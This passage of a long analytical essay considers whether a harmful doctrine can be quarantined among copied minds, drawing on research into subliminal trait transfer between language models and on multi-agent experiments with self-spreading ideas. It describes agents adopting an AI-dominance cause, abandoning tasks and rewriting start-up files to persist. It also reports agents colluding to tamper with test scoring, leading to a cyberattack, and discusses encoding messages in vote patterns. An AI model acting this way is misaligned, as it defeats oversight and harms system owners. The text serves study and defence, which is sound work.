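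Yudkowsky later said that he had not believed the argument, but had been appalled that someone would publish an idea they thought would harm its readers. But many outsiders concluded from the deletion that people at LessWrong were terrified of the idea. They reposted and discussed it elsewhere, and in 2014 the magazine *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. The ban probably brought a weak argument far more readers than it would otherwise have had.

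People call this the Streisand effect. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued to have an aerial photograph of her house removed from an online collection of pictures of the California coast. The picture had six downloads before the lawsuit, including two by her lawyers. In the following month more than 420,000 people visited the site. Stories like this are a biased sample, though, because people usually don't hear about suppression that works.

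*How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2017) examines the effect of the Chinese government's block of Instagram on 29 September 2014. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, one app for getting around the block rose from 1,229th to 6th among iPhone downloads in China in a single day. An estimated 8 to 16 million people, or 53 percent of Instagram's active users in China, kept using Instagram. The apps they used to get around the block also gave them access to sites that the government had blocked for years. Lantern reports that new Twitter accounts in mainland China rose by more than 600 percent on the day of the block.

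Hobbs and Roberts attribute this to habit more than to political anger. People wanted their photographs back, and the tool that restored them also opened everything else that was blocked. The older block on Twitter had worked very well until then, and only about 0.026 percent of Chinese internet users were on the site. Even the Instagram block cut off almost half of Instagram's users in China.

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, found that giving people in China free access to the uncensored internet did not by itself lead them to read politically sensitive news. Temporary encouragement did, and the habit lasted and changed what they knew and believed. However, these readers passed on only a little of what they learned to others.

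These results suggest that quietly holding back an idea that few copies have met may work quite well. Taking away something the copies already rely on is riskier. If the gatekeeper shuts down the forum where carers swap advice about medicines because some of them discussed promises there, the carers will look for another way to talk. They will probably find one, and the doctrine can spread that way too.

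The gatekeeper could also make holds less informative. Suppose it delays a hundred texts every week and picks ninety-nine of them at random. A carer who notices that a memo is late then has little reason to think it contains anything important. However, the copies have to put up with ninety-nine pointless delays for each useful one, and the method works only while nobody can tell the random delays from the real one. A hold that lasts for months will stand out unless some of the random ones last as long.

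### Exposed copies that talk

Sixty carers heard the doctrine in the trial, and any of them might tell someone. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how long groups of people can keep a secret. The model can be adapted to copies. If each of N exposed copies has a probability p of leaking the idea in any year, and they act independently, the probability of at least one leak within t years is

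1 − (1 − p)^(N × t).

Grimes's own formula differs slightly. It uses the probability of a leak in a year in place of the expected number of leaks, so its estimate of the first-year risk can't exceed 63 percent, however large the group is. For small groups the two formulas give almost the same answer.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders had exposed: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated. The estimates ranged from about 4 to about 250 leaks per million people per year. The table compares these with a rate of 1 percent, which might apply to copies that have made friends outside the quarantine.

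| Exposed copies | Risk of a leak in a year at Grimes's lowest rate | At Grimes's highest rate | At 1% per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 60 | 0.02% | 1.5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 22% | more than 99.9% |

The philosopher Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, criticises the estimates. All three secrets in the sample came out, and nobody knows how many others never have, so the sample probably makes secrets look harder to keep than they are. Grimes also counted whole organisations, such as all 30,000 employees of the NSA, although far fewer people knew about the surveillance. Counting too many people makes each person look less likely to leak, so this error makes secrets look easier to keep. Because the sizes of both errors are unknown, the estimated rates are useful only for showing how strongly the result depends on the rate used.

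Hagen also argues that a leak often achieves nothing, since people have confessed to famous conspiracies and hardly anyone believed them. This should reassure a gatekeeper less than a conspirator, because someone who reveals a crime has to persuade others that it happened, while a listener can judge an argument without trusting the person who repeats it. One carer who understood the doctrine and explained it clearly to a friend could be enough to get it past the quarantine.

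Short trials greatly reduce the risk of a leak. If each of sixty copies has a 1 percent chance of leaking per year, the chance that at least one leaks is 45 percent over a year but only about 1 percent over a week. Resetting the copies after the trial prevents later leaks. Grimes had calculated that the probability of exposure would fall again as the people who knew a secret died. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this mistake, because the chance that a secret has come out by a certain date can only grow as the date moves later.

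Grimes also suspected that removing people quickly would panic the rest and make them more likely to talk. Exposed carers who know that a reset is coming on Friday have a similar motive to talk if they value what they have learned, because Thursday is their last chance to save it. A doctrine that requires believers to spread it would raise the rate further, so a rate measured on ordinary secrets would be much too low.

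All these calculations assume that copies decide independently. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, in which Grimes applies the model to the pandemic, makes the same assumption about people. The assumption is doubtful for close duplicates. If a thousand exposed copies always decide alike, the chance of a leak in a year stays at 1 percent, the same as for one copy. But if one copy leaks the idea, all thousand do, each through different friends and colleagues.

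The copies' similarity therefore makes a secret safer in most years, but impossible to contain in a year when something prompts them all to talk. It also helps the gatekeeper predict what they would do. For example, if learning that the gatekeeper had lied to them would make all the exposed copies talk, then telling one copy in a sealed simulation might show how the other 999 would react. The gatekeeper could also prevent leaks of this kind by not lying to the copies.

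### Unexposed copies that think of it themselves

Even if nobody leaks the doctrine, other carers could come up with it on their own. They and whoever invented it began as copies of the same mind, and they still visit the same kinds of clients, make the same kinds of promises and lie awake worrying about the same kinds of falls.

Suppose a single copy would take a million years, on average, to think of the quarantined idea without being exposed to it. A billion unexposed copies would together think of it a thousand times a year, or about once every nine hours. They would rediscover it about nineteen times during a week-long quarantine.

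This again assumes that the copies think independently. Suppose instead that copies in similar circumstances think alike, and that the billion live in only a thousand distinct circumstances, with a million copies in each. Then there are only a thousand separate trains of thought. The idea returns about once in a thousand years, but when it does, it occurs to a million copies at once. A gatekeeper might be able to handle one rediscoverer every nine hours, by talking to each of them or putting them in quarantine, but no quarantine could cope with a million at once.

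The million carers are in a better position than the billion. At the same rate, and if they think independently, one of them would rediscover the doctrine about once a year, so a week's trial would have only a 2 percent chance of being interrupted. But hints make rediscovery more likely, because a carer who knows that there is a persuasive argument about promises can ask what would persuade a mind like its own, and is well placed to answer. If hints made rediscovery a hundred times more likely, the doctrine would return every three or four days. A ban that hints at the argument could therefore spread the idea more than the exposed copies would.

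The rate of one per million copy-years is invented, but human history gives some reason to expect rediscovery. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus separately, as Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace did the theory of natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They argued that an invention becomes likely once a culture has the necessary ingredients. The sociologist Robert Merton later suggested that most discoveries would turn out to have several independent discoverers if we could see the work that scientists abandon when someone else publishes first.

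Lists like these cannot give a rate of independent discovery, because nobody has counted the ideas that occurred to only one person and would otherwise have waited for centuries. The cases also come mostly from science and technology, where everyone is investigating the same world. Moral and religious doctrines might depend more on chance. But the discoverers on the list had only their culture in common, while the carers are also copies of the same mind, and every carer already has the ordinary ideas that the doctrine combines.

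Language models can be used to study how often similar minds produce the same idea. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. In its main example, 25 models each wrote fifty metaphors about time, and the answers seemed to fall into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found a different pattern. Rivers appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers and weavers in only 13.6 percent. There were many other comparisons, including a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Of the twelve topics they tried, time produced some of the least varied answers. They add that the original study never asked people the same questions, so it cannot show that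 models are more alike than humans. Changing only the prompt made the answers more varied.

The effectiveness of a quarantine depends heavily on how likely copies are to arrive at the doctrine on their own. If it is the obvious answer to a question that carers often ask, most of them will reach it without help, so hiding it is pointless. Even if it is a rare answer, it will keep turning up in a large population. If one copy in a thousand gives that answer, a million copies out of a billion facing the same question will think of it.

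Before imposing a quarantine, the gatekeeper can test how often copies come up with the doctrine on their own. It can start fresh copies from a saved state, describe the widow's fall to them, ask what they think about promises, and count how many arrive at the doctrine. It can then end or reset those copies so that the test doesn't spread it. If forty out of a hundred arrive at it, the gatekeeper should give up on secrecy and start writing a good reply. A count of zero doesn't show that a quarantine will last. Even if none of a thousand copies arrives at the doctrine, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, and at that rate three million of a billion copies given the same task would rediscover it.

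### Traits that spread through unrelated data

An exposed AI copy might pass on a change in itself through work that never mentions the change. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for cats, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They filtered the output to leave only numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often answered "cat".

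The effect was strong when teacher and student came from the same base model, the trained network that developers adapt for particular uses. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. If the student and teacher start with the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's output on any subject tends to move its weights in the same direction as the teacher's. Most of their attempts to pass traits between different models failed.

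Later experiments mostly confirm how much the shared base model matters. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes two students trained on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while the Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in a thousand before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a liking for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer between two different models. Skills can pass the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a more skilled teacher's answers to ordinary requests, but a student whose base model differed from the teacher's did not improve.

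Transfer can occur without a shared base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting weights, training data, size and design of small models. They found some transfer in every case, though it was usually much weaker than between models with the same base. Among their Pythia models, 97 percent of students with the same base model as their teacher ended up with a stronger preference than any student in a comparison group, and their typical gain was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the figures were 19 percent and 0.8 points.

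In other experiments, Tang and colleagues had the student write text, then trained it on the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word. Preferences passed between most pairs of models, and pairs that shared a base model had no consistent advantage. An exposed copy that grades an unexposed copy's writing in this detail may therefore be riskier than one that provides a list of numbers.

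Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on a training method that adjusts a model through a small add-on, and that it vanished when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues, however, did get transfer when training the whole model. Nief and colleagues also found that a trait may appear only when the model's standing instructions match those used in training. One student answered "wolf" 98 percent of the time under matching instructions and about 1 percent of the time under others. This makes the effect an unreliable way to spread traits, but a gatekeeper who tests a student under the wrong instructions could also miss the trait.

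In these experiments the students changed because someone trained them on the teacher's output. No one has shown that a carer runs the same risk by just reading an exposed colleague's rota. The danger arises if the operator trains the next version of the carers on everything the current ones write. No comparable effect is known in emulated brains. The studies also passed on only simple traits, mostly a liking for some animal, and no arguments. But a readiness to treat promises as lapsed might be more like a liking than an argument, and a new generation of carers could have it without hearing the reasons for it.

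Scrambling the data might not help either. Tang and colleagues built new sequences that kept only how often the teacher used each number. These still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in Pythia models, though much less in another model family. The safest precaution is not to train anything that shares the exposed copies' base model, including every copy in the population, on their output.

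### What a strict quarantine has to cut

Conversation is the most obvious route for an idea to spread, and the one researchers have studied most in experiments with groups of AI agents, so a strict quarantine has to stop exposed copies from talking to the others. It also has to keep them out of shared notes and memories, and stop anyone from saving their current state and starting new workers from it. Their writing must stay out of training data, and they must not grade the work of copies that are still learning. Testers who heard the doctrine must stay in quarantine too. Outside, the gatekeeper should say as little as possible about the quarantined idea without lying about it, and should not interfere with the channels that carers use for their work.

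The carers' answers can also carry an idea out of quarantine. If each of the sixty carers in the trial sends one yes or no under its own name, there are more than a billion billion possible patterns. That is enough to spell a short word, if copies that think alike arrive at the same code. If the gatekeeper publishes only the total number of yeses, there are just 61 possible messages. Publishing only the decision to release, hold or discard the doctrine reduces that to three. Each reduction makes smuggling harder but also gives the carers less information for judging the decision.

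A quarantine can't prevent the other copies from rediscovering an idea. It can only delay them, and the length of the delay depends on the size and variety of the population. It may be months among a million carers but only hours among a billion.

Copies inside such a quarantine can no longer teach the others or do their old jobs, but they can still be experimental subjects. They can also make claims that outsiders can check without hearing the doctrine. For example, if they say that carers miss the warning signs of a stroke, a doctor can look at the records.

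The quarantined copies can also prepare for the idea's return by looking for its weakest step, writing the clearest reply, and working out which promises would be dangerous to break. This gives the gatekeeper a reason not to reset all of them as soon as the trial ends. If a carer in another city thinks of the doctrine next March, people will want to know how converts behave after six months, and only copies that have lived with it that long can show them.

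## What experiments show about ideas spreading among AI agents

Researchers have run small experiments on how ideas spread among AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, keep files and send each other messages. The agents in these groups usually run on the same model, so they are copies of one mind with different contexts. The experiments give rough figures for how readily one copy converts another, but nobody has tested how far a doctrine would spread among a million copies.

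### A team of six

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, set up teams of six agents to work through a list of programming tasks. Five had ordinary instructions. The sixth had instructions that gave it a cause and told it to win the others over, and it could only send private messages. The causes were whale welfare, AI welfare, the dominance of one country (China, America or Germany) and the dominance of AI over people.

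The researchers bred these instructions over about nine generations. In each generation, a language model proposed variations, the researchers tested each one on a team, and the versions that spread best became the basis for the next. The resulting instructions were unusually good at spreading, so an ordinary opinion would probably spread less.

An agent may play along in conversation without having changed its mind, so the researchers looked at its private memory file. At the end of each run, they told the agent that its context was about to disappear and gave it one last turn to write down what mattered to it. Another model scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, for clear advocacy of the cause, counted as infection. This test can miss agents that were persuaded but didn't record it. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 scored low on AI welfare, apparently because it failed to write to the file.

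In one run, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up the cause of whales, began designing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact marine biologists, although they had no access to email. A team of Gemini 3 Flash agents converted to a belief in AI dominance, dropped their tasks, wrote manifestos and altered start-up files so that the message would reappear. Agents often discussed "purging" teammates who had not converted. Seriously harmful actions were rare, and agents tried to send commands to the cloud service hosting them in only one of 20 runs.

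AI dominance also spread in DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but it gained no converts in Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The harmless causes gained converts in nearly every model. All of them spread much less when the first carrier could reach only one teammate, who then had to pass the idea to the rest.

### A chain of agents that forget

The second experiment comes closer to a large population whose members meet briefly and are often reset. Two agents, each with its own files, exchanged messages for ten turns apiece. The researchers then wiped both contexts but kept the files, so an agent could retain the idea only if it had written it down. If the second agent had taken up the idea, the researchers paired it with a new agent and continued the chain in the same way.

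In the main version of this test, the ideas told agents to advertise a cryptocurrency, secretly mark a user's files, delete them, or install software from an unknown source. About 88 percent of converts copied the idea into their standing instructions, a file that the software shows the model whenever it wakes. These converts passed the idea on in 55 percent of their meetings, compared with 17 percent for converts that kept it in some other file. When converts in the second group failed, it was mostly because they woke without the idea in view, did something else, and never mentioned it.

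These figures give a threshold for growth. Suppose each carrier meets k agents that have not heard the idea and converts each with probability p. Each carrier creates k × p new carriers on average, so a single original carrier leads to about (k × p)ⁿ new carriers in round n. That number grows with each round if k × p is greater than 1, or equivalently if k is greater than 1/p.

| Where the carrier keeps the idea | Chance of passing it on (p) | Meetings needed for growth (1/p) |
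|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | 55% | 1.8 |
| Another file | 17% | 5.9 |
| The mixture found among converts | about 50% | about 2 |

If every carrier meets three newcomers, an idea in the standing instructions multiplies by 1.65 each round and reaches about 150 agents in the tenth round, while an idea in another file multiplies by 0.51 and soon disappears. Because luck matters early on, even an idea in the standing instructions has about a 15 percent chance of dying out if it starts with one carrier and the meetings are independent.

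The rule gives a gatekeeper a numerical target for containing the doctrine. If each carer talks to ten colleagues between resets, the chance of converting each colleague has to fall below 10 percent. The gatekeeper can also reduce the number of colleagues each carer talks to, or stop carers from editing the instructions they wake up with. Resetting carers every night doesn't remove the idea if they can leave notes for the morning.

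### How the message changed on the way

When Papadopoulos and colleagues passed causes along chains of up to ten meetings, the agents often kept recruiting after they had lost the original cause. One idea began as a call for AI supremacy and ended as a habit of waiting for humans to say what they wanted. A case for American dominance turned into respect for the Linux computers that the agents ran on. In another chain, the agents forgot about AI rights but kept greeting each new mind as real.

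Part of the change came from each agent retelling the idea in its own words, usually in a form that agents found easier to accept. The idea also appeared alongside the agents' existing instructions to be helpful and careful, and it took on some of both qualities. The breeding process eventually produced ideas that told carriers to copy the text word for word, and these changed much less.

This drift complicates staged exposure. A trial tests the current version of a doctrine, but a carer who hears it tenth-hand may get a version that nobody has tested. A filter that recognises the original wording could miss that version. Drift can also make a doctrine milder, as it did in these chains, so a gatekeeper that counts believers without checking what they believe may overestimate the danger.

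Many of the bred messages shared a peculiar style, full of talk about resonance, echoes, consciousness and science-fiction protocols. The style seems to have come mainly from the model that wrote the messages, which used it just as often before any selection. Removing it made many of the ideas less infectious, especially the harmful ones, but some still spread well, so a gatekeeper could not rely on screening for the style.

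### Why harmful ideas spread less

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a harmful self-spreading idea has to overcome that training in every new host. The ideas that succeeded presented the action as a service, such as routine maintenance, and agents that believed this were usually willing to recommend it to others. An attempt to breed an idea that made agents leak secrets failed completely on Claude Haiku 4.5. Refusal training only protects a host that recognises the harm. The carers' doctrine about promises looks considerate, so the training would probably do little to stop it.

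Stronger models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.4 spread the action ideas about as readily as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Even when the researchers planted an idea in Claude Sonnet 4.6's standing instructions, the model deleted the text and warned the other agent. The comparison between models is rough, because some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the team bred most of its ideas on two other models. However, the team also tried breeding ideas specifically against Sonnet and failed.

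Ideas spread more easily among agents with no defined role than among agents with work to do, mainly because working agents that carried an idea got distracted and forgot to recruit others. Agents were also warier when they thought they were on social media.

The most effective defence was a short paragraph in an agent's standing instructions, warning that some agents had caught self-spreading ideas and that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of one. No action idea got past it. Papadopoulos and colleagues then bred more than 150 new messages over 15 generations against Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that had this warning, and none spread beyond a single meeting. Ideas soon died out unless they told their carriers to recruit others, and warned agents recognised that instruction. Some warned agents persuaded the carrier to clean up its own files.

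### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted tens of thousands of them at its peak in early 2026. It became known for Crustafarianism, a religion that its agents appeared to have founded around the image of a crustacean shedding its shell. If the agents had really converted one another, this would be the best evidence so far of a doctrine spreading among copied minds outside a laboratory.

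Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million posts, discarded half as spam for a single digital token, and found about 2,000, by some 400 accounts, that seemed intended to start a self-spreading idea. In one campaign, seven accounts posting on matching schedules produced most of the traffic, and when they stopped, nearly all the others did too. A few agents had obeyed the request to repost, but there was no sign that they had recruited anyone.

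Crustafarianism did somewhat better. One account wrote most of the posts, but others joined in and continued briefly after it slowed down. To join, an agent ran a command that overwrote its standing instructions and memory, which is more like installing software than being persuaded. Other agents wrote fewer than ten of the posts that passed on this command. The religion was also popular among people online, so humans may have carried it from one agent to another. Much of the site's apparently spontaneous behaviour seems to have come from people directing bots. The researchers concluded that probably no self-spreading idea had succeeded on the site. They also tried to breed one for a replica of the site, but failed because unrelated posts diluted the message.

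Large groups of agents can still do harm. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the scoring of a test they were taking. Their efforts led to a successful cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case, possibly the same one, in which agents that were supposed to run in isolation found a shared channel and within days agreed on a plan that nobody had assigned them. Plans may spread faster when agents work on a common problem than when agents preach to one another.

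### Beliefs that need several backers

The 1/p rule assumes that each meeting has the same chance of converting someone. For some beliefs, though, one convinced colleague has almost no effect, while six almost always persuade an agent. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told agents that some number of their ten peers had accepted a claim, such as a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Boston, and asked whether they accepted it too. As the number of accepting peers increased, the probability of acceptance followed a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, staying low at first, then rising steeply and levelling off.

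Acceptance rose sharply with fewer supporting peers when a claim was more believable. One of the two small models tested needed about two supporting peers before it was more likely than not to accept a plausible temperature, five for a borderline one and nearly ten for an implausible one. Reliable sources lowered this threshold. Agents told to be sceptical never gave in, while agents told to be trusting accepted even implausible claims from very few peers.

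A threshold like this can make a doctrine look harmless when it is first released to a small random group. Suppose a carer takes up the doctrine only when at least five of its ten closest colleagues have. The gatekeeper releases it to 50,000 carers chosen at random from the million, and all of them adopt it. Only about one in 16,000 of the others will then have five converted colleagues, so the doctrine will seem barely able to spread. If the same 50,000 made up whole districts, carers along the borders would have enough converted colleagues to adopt it too. Banerjee and Moghaddas found a milder version of this effect in simulated groups of 30 agents. Borderline claims reached an average of 67 percent of the agents when neighbours tended to share neighbours, and 43 percent when the connections were mostly random. A gatekeeper who wants to know how a doctrine spreads should therefore release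 it to a few complete communities.

The same experiment bears on whether anyone can withdraw an idea after releasing it. The researchers added agents that would never give up the belief, increased their number until the whole group agreed, and then took away their support, but the group went on believing. The least plausible claims were the hardest to establish, but once everyone held them, they lasted as well as the others because each agent saw ten peers who agreed.

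Withdrawing the doctrine's text and silencing its advocates would thus probably not undo a release that had already persuaded a district. The gatekeeper could reset the district, but it would have to reset most of the believers at once, or those who remained might convert the fresh copies. It could also argue against the doctrine, though Banerjee and Moghaddas did not test this. In the experiments with people described earlier, most of the effect of an AI's arguments had worn off within ten months, but those people returned to friends who had not heard the arguments. The agents had no such friends and no way to check the weather.

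### Small groups that move large ones

In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model 3,309 personas drawn from a survey of Americans. A second agent talked with each persona for 30 turns, trying to make one of its existing beliefs more extreme. Sometimes the agent chose a belief the persona cared about, such as the value of time outdoors, and sometimes a trivial one, such as a preference for mountains over beaches.

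Both approaches led the personas to say they would give more money and time to the cause, and made them more willing to support violence for it. The effects were consistently larger for beliefs the personas already held, and they spread to related beliefs but mostly did not affect the trivial one. Flattery, emotional appeals, unverified claims and other tactics all worked, but none was best on every measure. What a persona says about money is weak evidence of what an agent would do with a bank account. Still, the result suggests that copies are most vulnerable to manipulation through the beliefs they most widely share. All million carers value kindness to clients, so an attacker who learns how to turn that value into fanaticism in one of them would probably find it easier to do the same to the rest.

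A few stubborn agents can also shift a group's opinion. Chen, Xie and colleagues placed five agents with fixed extreme opinions among 99 ordinary ones and had them discuss an election (*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, 2026). On a seven-point scale, the group's average moved 2.8 to 2.9 points towards the extremists in three of the models tested, but only 0.9 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The extremists' own ratings could account for at most 0.3 points of the shift. But the figures compare opinions before and after the discussion, so discussion itself may have caused some of the movement.

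The most precise studies of how a minority can sway a group of agents use conventions, where agents gain by making the same choice as others. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had pairs of agents name an object and rewarded them when the names matched. Once a group of 24 or 48 had settled on a name, they added agents that always used a different one. The share of these agents needed to tip the whole group ranged from 2 percent to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which name the group had started with. Groups using one model abandoned its weaker name even when no such agents were added. In comparable experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25 percent.

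The number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depends on their position in the network. Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents, using choices extracted from four models. On their most uneven network, committed agents typically had to make up 16 percent of the population if placed at random, 35 percent if placed among the least connected, and only 3 percent if placed among the best connected. So the supervisors and trainers who talk to everyone should be the last carers to hear a risky doctrine. Removing connections made agreement up to twelve times slower, but in most models it also made an established convention easier to overturn.

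A population can also reach a convention by stages. In one set of simulations, Flint and colleagues found that a 3 percent minority could move agents from one convention to a second, while the reverse move took more than 63 percent. Because thresholds are so uneven, moving a group to an intermediate convention first sometimes takes less total effort than moving it directly. This was true of fewer than 10 percent of the routes with one intermediate stop. It is still a problem for a gatekeeper who tests each idea separately, because a harmless doctrine may make the carers receptive to a later one they would otherwise have rejected.

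Names for objects are arbitrary, unlike a doctrine about promises. A carer who thinks her colleagues are wrong gains little by agreeing with them, unless the job depends on everyone following the same rule. These tipping points are therefore most relevant to practices that carers must share, such as deciding when to call a family.

### Preparing minds instead of isolating them

A warning prepares copies to meet an idea instead of keeping them ignorant of it, as a quarantine does. In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire reasoned that people's beliefs should be easy to overturn if nobody has attacked them before, much as a body raised without germs is easy to infect. (John Stuart Mill had made a similar point about opinions that nobody challenges.) McGuire tested his idea on truisms, such as the advice to brush your teeth after every meal.

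In a 1961 experiment by William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis, people who read no attack on a truism rated their agreement with it at about 12.6 out of 15. Agreement fell to 6.6 among those who read a strong attack. Reading arguments for the truism before the attack hardly helped, leaving agreement at 7.4. But agreement stayed at 10.3 among people who had first seen weak versions of the opposing arguments, together with replies. This preparation, which McGuire called inoculation, prevented about 60 percent of the drop. In a companion experiment, it worked nearly as well against arguments it had not mentioned.

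A strict quarantine leaves copies like McGuire's unprepared readers. Carers who have never heard anyone question a promise may have no answer when the doctrine leaks or when one of them thinks of it independently. Since a quarantine can only delay rediscovery, the delay is most useful if someone uses it to prepare the other copies.

In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested inoculation outside the laboratory by showing YouTube users short video advertisements that explained two common manipulation tricks, emotionally charged language and false choices. Among more than 20,000 users, those who had seen an advertisement correctly answered a test question about the trick about 5 percent more often. Users answered only one question, within a day of seeing the video, so the result is little evidence of whether they would resist a persuasive lie a month later.

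A more serious criticism is that inoculation may make people suspicious of everything. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of inoculation games in 2023 and found that players had become more likely to call both true and false headlines false, but no better at telling them apart. A 2025 meta-analysis by Almog Simchon and colleagues instead found better discrimination and no general increase in distrust. The dispute is unresolved, but an operator who inoculates copies should measure how many good ideas they reject as well as how many bad ones, because copies that had only become more suspicious would also reject more bad ideas.

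This objection applies to the warning that worked so well for AI agents. The warning's sign of a mind virus is a request to act and pass the message on. A notice for every carer to check a client's new medicine and tell the next shift contains the same kind of request, as does a safety recall or a justified complaint about mistreatment. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which behaves as though it always carries the warning, resisted attempts to breed ideas that would spread to it, even when those ideas called for harmless actions. The warning also includes a request to help stop the spread, and the agents that cured others were passing it on, so a reader who applied it strictly would have to reject it.

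It would also miss the doctrine about promises, which doesn't ask anyone to recruit. A carer explains the doctrine because a colleague asks why it rang the widow's daughter. Preparing carers for an idea like this means showing them a weak form of the argument and a good reply. Whoever writes the reply must already have heard the argument and must have good grounds for thinking the doctrine false, because inoculation would protect a false belief just as well as a true one. Inoculation also gives the carers a hint, which makes them more likely to rediscover the doctrine.

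Preparing copied agents takes less work than preparing people, because an operator can teach one carer and start the rest from its saved state. Every new copy then starts out having just learned the lesson, but also shares any mistakes in it. Current evidence suggests that preparation works better than isolation for an idea that is common, likely to return and already understood. Isolation is more useful when an idea is new and a fair reply to it has yet to be written.

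### Whether emulated humans would behave the same way

The arithmetic of 1/p applies to any mind that can pass on an idea, but the measured values of p come from particular AI models. Most converted agents wrote the idea into a file of instructions that they read each morning as a description of themselves, and people have no such file. Developers have also trained these models to follow instructions, which may strengthen the effect of both a stranger's message and an official warning. The brief warning described earlier cut the effect of AI persuasion on people by about half, but it gave agents near-total immunity.

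Researchers who run these experiments are cautious about comparing AI agents with people. Seckin and colleagues state that AI agents are not models of humans, and that their results do not show how easily an AI could radicalise a person. Flint Ashery and colleagues see broad similarities between AI agents and people in how conventions form and reach tipping points, but they also found group biases that may be peculiar to language models. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes social simulation with language models as an emerging but still unreliable method.

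For emulated humans, experiments on people should be a better guide than experiments on Gemini or Claude. McGuire's results and the 25 percent tipping point should carry over more easily, although both come from varied groups. Copies of one person might share nearly the same threshold, so a thousand of them might all resist a minority of 24 percent but all give way to one of 26 percent.

The chain of forgetful agents may still resemble one kind of emulation, Hanson's spurs. A spur lasts only a working day, so whatever it learns is lost unless it tells others or writes it down. A spur that trusts notes from earlier copies of itself would be much like an agent reading its standing instructions, and its notes would need as much protection as its mind.

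## Freedom of thought and inquiry for the copies kept waiting

While sixty carers in quarantine argue about promises, nearly a million others go on working, and the gatekeeper will not let them hear the argument. They are in no pain, and most might never miss hearing it. If the gatekeeper wrongs them, it is by deciding what they may think about. Philosophers have long tried to explain why governments should not do this to citizens, but they mostly had permanent bans in mind, and only some of their arguments also count against temporary delays.

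### Mill's four arguments

John Stuart Mill gives four arguments for free discussion in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). The first is that a silenced opinion may be true, because the people who silence it are fallible. If it is true, everyone else loses the chance to correct an error. Mill considers the objection that governments already levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, so they should also be free to suppress doctrines they sincerely believe are harmful. He answers that people can rely on an opinion only if others have been free to attack it and have failed to refute it. A government that forbids attacks on its opinion therefore loses its reason to be confident in it.

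A ban on the doctrine about promises would put the carers in this position. They would go on keeping every promise, but nobody could say whether the practice would survive criticism. A trial can be part of that criticism if the exposed carers may defend the doctrine to someone with the power to release it. Claiming to judge only whether the doctrine is safe would not help the gatekeeper. Mill points out that an opinion's usefulness is as open to dispute as its truth, and depends partly on its truth. Whether ringing the widow's daughter does harm depends partly on whether carers are right to ring her.

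Mill's example of a conscientious gatekeeper is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, who persecuted Christianity because he thought reverence for the gods held society together. A staged exposure would probably have confirmed his fears, because exposed Romans would have stopped sacrificing to the gods and an unexposed panel would have found this alarming.

If the doctrine is true, even an honest trial leaves the carers in error until it ends. If the doctrine has a 20 percent chance of being true, and would prevent one death a week if it were, a week's delay would result in 0.2 deaths on average, while a ban would result in about ten every year. The delay could also be much longer for the copies, because emulations might run much faster than human brains. At a thousand times human speed, a week outside would last 19 years for a waiting copy.

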